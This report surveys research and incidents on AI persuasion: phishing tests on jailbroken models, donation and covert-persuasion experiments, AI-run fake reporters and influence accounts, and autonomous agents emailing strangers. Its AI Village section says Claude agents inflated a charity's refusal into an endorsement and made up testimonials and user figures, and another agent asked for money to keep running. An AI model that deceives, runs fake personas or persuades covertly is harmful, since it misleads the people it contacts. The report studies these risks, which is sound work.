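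The terms participants had agreed to probably also raised the click rate. They had told the researchers their field of work and were expecting emails related to it, so a relevant offer from a stranger was less suspicious that week than usual. When asked why they had or had not clicked, about 40% of people in the AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% of the expert group and nobody in the control group.

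In 2025 Heiding repeated the exercise with older people, working with the news agency Reuters. According to the Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, 108 older Americans took part as unpaid volunteers. They received emails from a set of nine, which reporters had produced with five chatbots and chosen as the most likely to work. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and five of the nine emails drew at least one click. Heiding and Lermen (2025) write in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that the emails "successfully compromised" those who clicked. But the test ended at the click, and nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

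The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AI emails work better on older people than the scams they already get. For comparison, Reuters cites a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own employees and fooled 5.8% of recipients. The study's 11% isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of volunteers who clicked on at least one message, and each volunteer got between one and three, according to *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, a post on the study. If the average was two, the rate per email was a little under 6%, about the same as Proofpoint's. The most successful email had a rate of about 9%.

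One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had received an offer of senior discounts. He told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount and could not explain why he had clicked. Because clicking takes only a second and hardly any conviction, it is the easiest of these outcomes to obtain and the least informative about what people believe.

### Donations after a ten-minute conversation

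*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers persuaded people to donate to charity. The canvassers were from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They consented to a text conversation but did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. Each talked to the AI, to a canvasser, or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

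Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, which is the basis for the paper's statement that AI was more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more.

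In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the team offered the same people a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave this time. This result is disappointing for a charity that wants regular donors, but it would not matter to a fraudster or an agent that needs only one payment.

Three other experiments in the paper measured political opinions and help explain the AI's advantage. Champion debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI moved opinions by about 14 percentage points and the debaters by 8. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how much it changed opinions, and false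 claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

The AI's lead over experts therefore depended on people reading a lot of text. Participants in a paid session read that much, but someone checking email between jobs may stop after the second line. An agent restricted to short emails might lose most of that lead, though it would still argue about as well as a well-prepared champion debater.

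Discussing money with an AI does not necessarily change what people do with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person, knowing which it was, and the rest decided without a conversation. Neither kind of conversation changed their decisions. ChatGPT's role was to advise, whereas Claude in the donation study was instructed to raise money. That instruction is the most likely reason the results differed, but the stakes and the charity were also different.

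### Eight weeks of covert advocacy

The longest experiment left it to chance whether the subject came up at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and divided them at random into three groups:

- One group's chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was doing so.
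- The second group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group had the ordinary chatbot and then one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. An effect this small is hard to distinguish from zero, even with 3,160 people. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

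The open and covert conditions differed in more than secrecy, so this result doesn't prove that open persuasion works better than secret persuasion. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention it, and people mostly ask chatbots about other things. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and those users changed their minds as much as people in the open conversation did, the average effect across the whole covert group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the team measured. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

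Velez and colleagues similarly conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies when they force people to debate a chatbot, because chatbots can't force a debate on their users in ordinary use. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it applies less well to agents that can send messages. Such an agent can raise any subject in the first line of an email, although the recipient can still delete the email.

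The participants were also users rather than third parties. They had chosen to talk to the chatbot and kept coming back, so it was more familiar to them than a stranger's email would be. The covert chatbot still had very little effect, even though that familiarity should have helped it.

### Does secrecy help?

Several studies have isolated the effect of secrecy by keeping the messages the same and changing only what people know about them. They suggest that the effect depends a good deal on what the sender hides.

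Hiding that a message comes from an AI seems to make it little more persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by either an AI or a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the label made no difference, although most participants believed it. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model, which some of them thought was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. This may not hold for convictions that people care about more than when they exercise.

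Senders gain more by hiding their intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Only the disclosure differed between the three groups. The chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was there to persuade them, even though the researchers had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar result from a brief warning before the conversation.

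These results make the eight-week experiment less paradoxical. If the message and the recipient's attention are the same, a sender is probably more effective when it conceals its purpose. But a full conversation with an openly partisan chatbot is still far more persuasive than a few hidden nudges. The phishing tests hid the purpose completely, while the donation study hid only what kind of partner people had, which may also explain part of the difference between their results.

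### Attention, replies and the kind of outcome

| Experiment | How people came to the message | Length of exchange | Outcome | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | In their inbox, after signing up for marketing emails | One email | Click | 42 points above an ordinary scam email |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | In their inbox, after volunteering | One to three emails | Click | 11% clicked; no control group |
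| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | In a paid session | Median of five turns and ten minutes | Share of a £1 bonus given | 21 points above control |
| Velez and colleagues, open | In a conversation the team assigned | One conversation | Opinion | 21 points |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | While using a chatbot for other things | Whenever the topic arose in eight weeks | Opinion | 1 point |

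The two figures of 21 points in the table match by coincidence. One means 21 pence more per person out of a pound, and the other means 21 more people in 100 on one side of a policy question. They can't be converted into each other or into clicks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether the conversations that change opinions most also change behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that work as showing that the two effects can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to make people act. An agent that is good at changing opinions may therefore be mediocre at getting signatures, and an email that gets clicks may not change what people think.

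Attention explains more of the spread in results than the outcome measured does. The donation study's results include only people who began a conversation and passed an engagement check. Outside a study, most people never start a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates in the 2026 American midterm elections who had chatbots text voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites figures from one campaign, in which 1.7% of the targeted voters answered and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

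Because so few voters replied, a large effect on them would be a small effect on average. If those who replied had changed their minds by about 14 points, as much as the paid participants in the opinion experiments, the average change among everyone the campaign texted would be roughly a quarter of a point. Voters who read the text without replying might add to that average. People who answer a political text from a stranger are also unusual, and may be more open to persuasion or already on the candidate's side.

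Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world at all. One piece of evidence is that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weak, because AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements, and nobody knows how the party would have done without them. The reply rate is better evidence, because it measures whether people reply at all, a step that the laboratory studies skip.

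People's willingness to reply limits the length of an exchange, but a message can persuade without a reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single static message from the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A single message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. This suggests that an agent's emails may still influence people who read them to the end but never reply.

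### From paid participants to strangers

The comparisons within each study generalize better than the absolute rates. In the donation study, similar people in similar sessions gave more when an AI asked them than when professional fundraisers did. There is no obvious reason for that order to reverse among strangers who read a message to the end, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to be what limits an agent's influence. An agent also would not need the £140 an hour that the canvassers were paid.

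These results don't justify expecting 54% of strangers to click or a cold email to raise 21 pence per recipient, because the researchers had recruited the audience in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never opt into conversations like those in their study may respond differently. The test on older people comes closest to ordinary unsolicited mail, since the emails arrived in inboxes and nobody was paid to open them. But the volunteers knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful or more trusting.

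The finding about disclosure also applies to agents' emails. People resist a message more when they know it is meant to persuade them, but an agent's email to a stranger may look like an ordinary enquiry. If the labelling experiments are right, adding "written by AI" at the bottom would not restore that resistance, because the label doesn't tell the recipient what the sender wants.

No model in these experiments chose its own recipients or decided to write again to someone who had ignored it, though agents can do both. The AI in the conversation studies was also a stranger to the people it talked to, unlike an agent that writes from its user's mailbox. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which text messages between friends were unusually effective at getting people to vote. An agent writing to its user's friends could get past the step at which most of the campaign's texts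 failed.

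## Invented reporters and AI-assisted influence campaigns

Unlike the researchers who ran the experiments, outsiders studying a real campaign have no record of who received which message. In the 2025 and 2026 campaigns described here, people chose the aim and AI handled some of the contact with strangers, but its share varied greatly.

### The reporter who wrote to Encode

Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an American advocacy group that works on AI policy. In April 2026 a Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed him for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email's framing was loaded, it gave the full title of the unwritten article, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

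Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in the group's Model Republic on 24 April, reports that searches found no Michael Chen connected with Acutus. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified the email as entirely machine-generated. Chen was almost certainly a **fake identity**, an account or persona presented as a real, independent person when no such person exists.

Chen had been writing to people for at least two months. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email asking the group, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, to respond to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, did answer a request from the site, and wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists. The article that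 quoted him, on hiring for skills rather than degrees, came out eight days before a bill on the subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* overstates the evidence by crediting the site with nearly 100 articles containing real quotes that fake writers had gathered. Acutus had published 94 articles, but Fuller is the only interviewee Johnston could name. Many of the other quotes had already appeared elsewhere on the web, and some came from anonymous Republican strategists whose existence nobody can check.

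### How much of the site ran by itself

Pangram flagged 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so, which left three that looked human. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code is better evidence. Acutus had left parts of its editorial software in a file that every visitor's browser downloads, and a public web address returned the whole story database with a record of how each article was made. From these, Johnston reconstructed the process:

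1. Someone creates a topic, enters background information for the AI, and can suggest questions for an "AI interviewer".
2. A "reporter agent" submits written interviews, which appear in the dashboard for review.
3. Someone clicks a button and the AI writes a draft. Another button makes it start again.
4. The AI checks the draft for style, accurate quotes, sources and facts, and proposes corrections.
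5. Someone, presumably a person, settles each correction and publishes the article.

In the last step, the median time between settling the first correction and the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though the AI reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs revision". A person can click through a list of corrections in 44 seconds but can't find out whether a quote is genuine. The Zurich researchers reviewed their material more closely, since they read what they posted.

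The interview step is less certain. The code shows that the software had a place for interviews from an agent, but not that the agent found its own recipients or sent its own emails. A person may have pasted the agent's text into an ordinary mail program. Johnston calls the reconstruction a best guess, and that description fits this step.

### Who was behind it

The Acutus site did not name its owner, so Johnston relied on indirect evidence. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. One Acutus article quoted Hynes as an expert without mentioning any connection, and much of the site's coverage favoured industries and groups on Novus's client list.

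That list also includes Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC that has $125 million and opposes state regulation of AI. The super PAC's main funders are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they stay formally independent of the candidates.

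Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which was fair when the story broke. A later statement from the super PAC Leading the Future, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, strengthened the evidence for part of the connection. The super PAC denied having known of Acutus before the article appeared. It said that a third-party vendor seemed to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The statement doesn't establish who owned the site or who ordered which articles.

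OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or its sister organisation and had not funded either. In June it added that Brockman's support was personal and that the company neither directs the super PAC nor has visibility into its operations. Obsolete finds this unconvincing because Brockman gave $25 million and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set the group up. Those ties are a reasonable objection to the company's account of its politics, but they are not evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew about Michael Chen. Johnston's suggestion that the site may have run on OpenAI's own models is speculation.

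### Few readers, awkward emails

According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Acutus had almost no traffic or social media engagement, and by August it had published nothing new since the exposure. The article also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which counted more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. Most of these sites presumably also struggle to find readers.

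Acutus also tried to reach readers indirectly. It offered its stories free to other publishers and invited AI companies to crawl them, perhaps hoping that chatbots would repeat the contents. Visitor counts would not include people reached in these ways, though Johnston reports no sign that either method worked.

The site's emails may have had more effect than its articles. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, over a remark about people burning down data centres. Acutus reported that it had asked every listed client of Sherman's video firm whether they would keep working with him, and that one had privately indicated that it no longer did. Nobody has confirmed this, and the client may have left long before it was contacted. But if the emails went out, an invented reporter was asking Sherman's clients to reconsider working with him, which could hurt him even if nobody read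 the article.

### The Russian front and its real employees

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the region's Indian diaspora. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

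Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's employees were real people who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, did their research in good faith and produced much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

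Their most successful episode involved schools in Peru. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority. They got some schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

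The outside reports matter because the operators' own claims are unreliable. OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The event at the school is still one of the few cases here where a deceptive message evidently changed what strangers did. The sender's apparent authority probably convinced the school, and a person could have written that email without AI.

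### Seven journalists and a lot of ignored comments

The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors at small and medium-sized publications, whereas Acutus's Michael Chen wrote to sources. OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and help prepare the pitches. OpenAI could not identify the operators, but thought their activity looked like that of a commercial firm working for hire.

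The total combines different kinds of publication. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. Antoniuk mentions that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, which indicates its potential audience rather than how many people read a given article.

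The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns in its report, OpenAI found that false stories in established media, which already have readers, seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's lead investigator of such campaigns, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with producing content but not with distributing it, which is the main challenge.

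Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, and that these were its first reports of operations it considers high-impact. The Russian campaign got the higher rating although AI did less of its public work, so the ratings don't show how much AI contributed. OpenAI was most struck by how closely both operations resembled complex campaigns from before the AI age. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which OpenAI published six weeks earlier, exposed another Russian effort to promote a supposed expert institute, this one based in Israel.

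Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it had helped get them caught. He thought the Iranians had gained more because AI gave them prose that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier.

### Writing posts and running accounts

In the Russian and Iranian campaigns, AI mostly produced text, and people decided what to do with it. Running an account also involves logging in, choosing which posts to answer, and leaving most alone. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an intermediate case. Operators who used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and the tools it helped build could then run without it.

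Anthropic had reported a more complete handover in April 2025. AI Incident Database's *Influence-as-a-service operators* describes a service, detected by Anthropic in March, that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts. The service appears to have been commercial, with clients in several countries, and Anthropic identified at least four separate campaigns. Claude wrote prompts for image generators and replies in each persona's voice and native language. It also decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the account's political persona. Anthropic considered this function especially novel, as quoted in the AI Incident Database.

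This is closer to an AI agent than anything in the Zurich experiment, because the model's output directly determined what the accounts did. It also makes a campaign harder to study, because a like contains no text. Programs that look for AI-written prose can't detect it, and tests of how convincing a model's arguments are don't cover it. Likes can still make a post look popular, and an account that reacts only to what its supposed owner would care about looks more like a person than one that answers everything.

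| Campaign | What AI did | What people did | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acutus | Drafted and checked articles; apparently conducted written interviews | Chose topics, supplied background, approved and published | 94 articles, four posts on X, one named interviewee |
| Russian front | Wrote internal reports, fake documents and audio scripts | Ran the front, recruited staff, did the research | Official denials, a school event, a politician's response |
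| Iranian journalists | Polished articles; drafted pitches and comments | Chose outlets and ran the seven identities | Nearly 100 articles; little response to comments |
| Influence service | Wrote replies; decided when to comment, like or share | Sold the service and set the political aims | More than 100 accounts in at least four campaigns |

### Could a swarm fake public agreement?

The table describes what operators have done so far. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that language models combined with software for coordinating many agents will produce swarms that work together without supervision, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. People judge whether a view is normal partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 40 members of a local group appear to have reached the same opinion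 independently, the rest may adopt it or keep quiet, even if no single post was particularly persuasive.

The experiments described earlier measured how often people clicked, donated or changed their minds, but none tested whether a fake crowd would work. Each gave people one AI speaker at a time, and even the Zurich accounts rarely appeared in the same thread.

The Iranian comments come closest to testing whether large quantities of easily produced text are enough to make a campaign dangerous, and they did poorly. Fake comments have no effect if nobody sees them, and generating more doesn't mean a platform will show them to anyone. The Zurich team had a related problem with the accounts that Reddit's filters hid. If quantity were enough, Acutus and the Iranian commenters should have done much better.

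Schroeder and colleagues could rightly reply that these operators weren't running swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for African countries, builds on their work to define a malicious swarm as several AI-enabled agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared or mutually relevant information, adapt to the response they get, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. The paper explicitly excludes campaigns that people lead with the help of generative AI, which covers both of the operations OpenAI exposed in October and probably Acutus. The influence service comes closer because it used personas and Claude made some of the decisions, but people set the clients' aims, and it is unclear how far the accounts learned from results.

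A real swarm would also distribute its content differently. An agent that spends six months discussing bus routes in a neighbourhood group has an audience by the time it mentions an election, unlike unknown accounts that post batches of comments. This is the strongest reason to take the argument seriously despite the low numbers so far, but it is a prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the impact of swarms is not predetermined.

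The known cases are also a biased sample because they include only campaigns that somebody caught. A clumsy email exposed Michael Chen, and the RussRussian operators gave ChatGPT their internal reports. AI companies mainly see what happens on their own services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. A slow-moving swarm on a privately run model would be much less likely to appear in such reports, so its absence from them is only weak evidence that none exists.

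Anthropic has tested how much of an influence campaign Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could run. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation, describes two scenarios with 70 success criteria each. Without full safety training, the model did better than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate the delivery of content or carry out social engineering at scale by itself, and a swarm would need all of these abilities. The version with full safety training refused both scenarios from the start. Anthropic has since released newer models.

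## Unrequested emails and police reports sent by agents

The agents in AI Village choose whom to contact themselves, whereas in the campaigns that people directed, a person chose the editors, sources or schools. Sage, an American non-profit, started this public experiment in April 2025 with four agents, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account, and a goal usually lasts one to three weeks. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight, which is 27 times as many agent-hours.

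### How two refusals became an endorsement

One goal in 2025 was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and it and three other Claude agents began promoting the tool to charities by email. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on the project's own site, Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. In an earlier version of the post, Tekofsky wrote that the agents had *sent* about 300, and other writers quoted that wording.

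Most of the emails contained false statements, and the origins of some of these can be traced in the project's logs. Heifer International was the only charity that answered. Two of its representatives replied, each to a different agent, and both declined. Opus 4.1 understood the reply it received as a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that people who had taken the time to decline must have reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it and that this was "social proof".

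The claim then grew from email to email. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, though another agent in the Village had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two further charities that were about to do the same. Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's version in its memory file, which is included in every prompt it receives. It still eventually described the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally".

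The emails about the game contained false claims that did not come from misreading a reply. Sonnet 4.5 told the makers of a gaming channel that it had followed them for years. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the game, Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and player numbers. Except for Sonnet 4.5, the agents wrote accurate emails at first and began making false claims after about five to ten, so a test of one message per agent would have missed the change.

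Sonnet 4.5's first report about Heifer was probably an **error**, meaning the agent acted on a false belief. **Overreach** means taking a step that the user or operator had not authorised, even if everything in the message is true. An agent shows **intent to influence** when it writes something to change what the recipient thinks or does, and the evidence for this is in its task and working notes. One email can involve all three.

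The agents that sent the Village emails were promoting something, so they clearly intended to influence the recipients. It is harder to establish whether they also intended to deceive them. In the records of 16 models, Tekofsky found no case of an agent writing down a plan to lie and then lying. The closest example is a note that Sonnet 3.7 made while inventing player numbers, which reads "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The agent had worked out what sort of evidence would impress a journalist, had none, and made some up. A journalist who believed the numbers would have been misled whether or not the agent intended it.

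The made-up claims don't seem to have worked. The known result of the poverty emails is that two people at Heifer spent time writing refusals, and Tekofsky doesn't report any charity adopting the tool. Among the other models, GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar false endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Seven emails each are too few to rank the models, especially if the drift begins only after five or ten.

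### Random acts of kindness

For Christmas Day 2025 Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness." One result was an email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go language and the text encoding that most of the internet uses. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, downloaded the records behind the project's public replay page and reconstructed how it happened:

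1. At 18:37 UTC the agent reported that it had found Pike's address. GitHub, a site for sharing code, normally hides addresses, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals the author's. The agent had typed the address into Gmail when its session ended.
2. Two minutes later it had added a subject line thanking Pike for decades of innovation.
3. By 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career, but had not yet checked them on the screen.
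4. At 18:43 it clicked "send". It saw Gmail's confirmation, checked that the number of messages in the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, and declared the third act of kindness complete.

The agent had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, about 15 minutes apart. It was considering three other famous programmers for the fourth act. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked a non-profit that teaches programming to researchers and added that no reply was needed.

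That goal did not mention email, but the agents could not help anyone physically and had no relationships outside the project, so messaging a stranger was one of the few kind acts available to them. The goal also had no natural end, since there was always another deserving programmer. The agent judged its success by an increase in the number of messages in its Sent folder, which would have risen however the recipient reacted.

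In a post on Bluesky, a social network, Pike attacked AI companies for the money and resources they consume and for having machines thank him for striving for simpler software. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. The email gave the model's name, linked to the project and warned that the conversation would be public. This disclosure could hardly have helped, because what insulted Pike was that a machine had written the email. It also misdirected some of the anger. Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had made the model but had no part in the experiment.

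The message contained no invented endorsement and asked for nothing. It is also hard to say the agent overreached, since Sage had set the goal, supplied the mailbox and not forbidden emails to strangers. Willison blames the people running the experiment. On this view, they were wrong to let agents take up strangers' time without a person reviewing the messages, and the factual mistakes in the earlier emails were a side issue.

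Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the team had not really dealt with the issue before because the agents had emailed few people until recently. Sage then told the agents, in a line added to their prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have made the change when the agents sent the poverty emails, though he thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He said the agents were so far accepting the instruction and "switching their approach completely".

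That report came from the operator on the first day, and results from months later would be more informative. The agents could still send email. Willison first thought that Sage should simply have taken away their accounts, but then realised that they could open new ones in a browser. A prompt at least covers every way of sending email, as long as the model follows it.

Some later experiments were more intrusive. Willison (2026) quotes an account from May 2026 of an agent that dealt with suppliers and public bodies. The agent submitted a document with poor AI-made diagrams to the police, who sent it back for revision. When it made mistakes in its orders, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the orders. Pike could delete the email he received, but a supplier has to sort out a wrong order and a police employee has to process an application.

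### Requests for work and money

In February 2026 the philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email about one of his recent papers. Fast Company reports that the sender introduced itself in the second paragraph as Claude Sonnet, an autonomous agent with a memory that lasted between sessions, and said that Shevlin's work addressed questions it actually faced. Shevlin was surprised by how sophisticated the email was and posted about it online. More agents then wrote to him with follow-up questions about the post. Agents that search the web can find public posts like this one and contact the people who wrote them.

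Other agents asked for money. One wrote to Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, asking him to help pay for its continued existence, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier published two such messages in September 2026. The sender of the first called itself Tenner and said its operator had given it a server, a digital wallet with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said the operator had told it not to borrow his or her identity, forge documents or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. Tenner did not ask for money. According to the email, it had been unable to open accounts because of puzzles on several sites, blocks on data-centre addresses, minimum account ages, and payment services that take days to release funds. It had not reached an identity check on any site.

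This is some evidence that the sign-up puzzles work, although Tenner explained that its small server had no room for a real browser, so a computer-use agent might have done better. Tenner had less trouble sending email. It had made itself an address without buying a domain or giving a phone number, and the receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. It also complained that websites block agents whether or not they identify themselves, which rewards concealment.

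The second agent had surveyed the registration forms of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Eight of 257 sites that require a written application included an instruction meant to catch bots, such as a request to solve a sum, which a human applicant would ignore. One of these instructions was in invisible characters. The agent offered Schneier its findings as something "worth a link", and he published both emails in full.

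The only evidence that these agents acted alone is their own statements. In a comment on Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a reader suggested that people might be posing as autonomous agents for attention. Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI. Writing style can show that a model wrote the text, but not who decided to send it.

### The iLands agents

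The source of the iLands emails is clearer, because they came from one platform whose founder has explained how it works. People create agents there, and the agents publish things, offer services and try to cover their own costs. In a statement reposted by Smith (2026), the founder, Kaixin Tang, said that "tokens" pay for an agent's computing and that 1,000 of them correspond to about $1. New agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average. An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into "Deep Rest", which Tang calls recoverable.

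At the average rate, an agent that starts with 3,000 tokens runs out after 13 days unless it earns something, and one with 10,000 runs out after about six weeks. If its income converts at the same rate, a single $20 sale would fund it for another 87 days. An agent that sent ten emails a day could therefore cover its costs if one recipient in 870 bought something, whereas a human freelancer would give up long before sending that many.

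The freelance writer Ernie Smith got more than a dozen unrequested pitches from AI agents in three days, as he recounts in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). The first came from an agent named Leo Ashford, which pointed out that the error page on Smith's website repeated a myth and offered its services as a researcher. The usual price was about $25. Smith does this kind of research for a living and found it insulting that a machine offered to do it for him.

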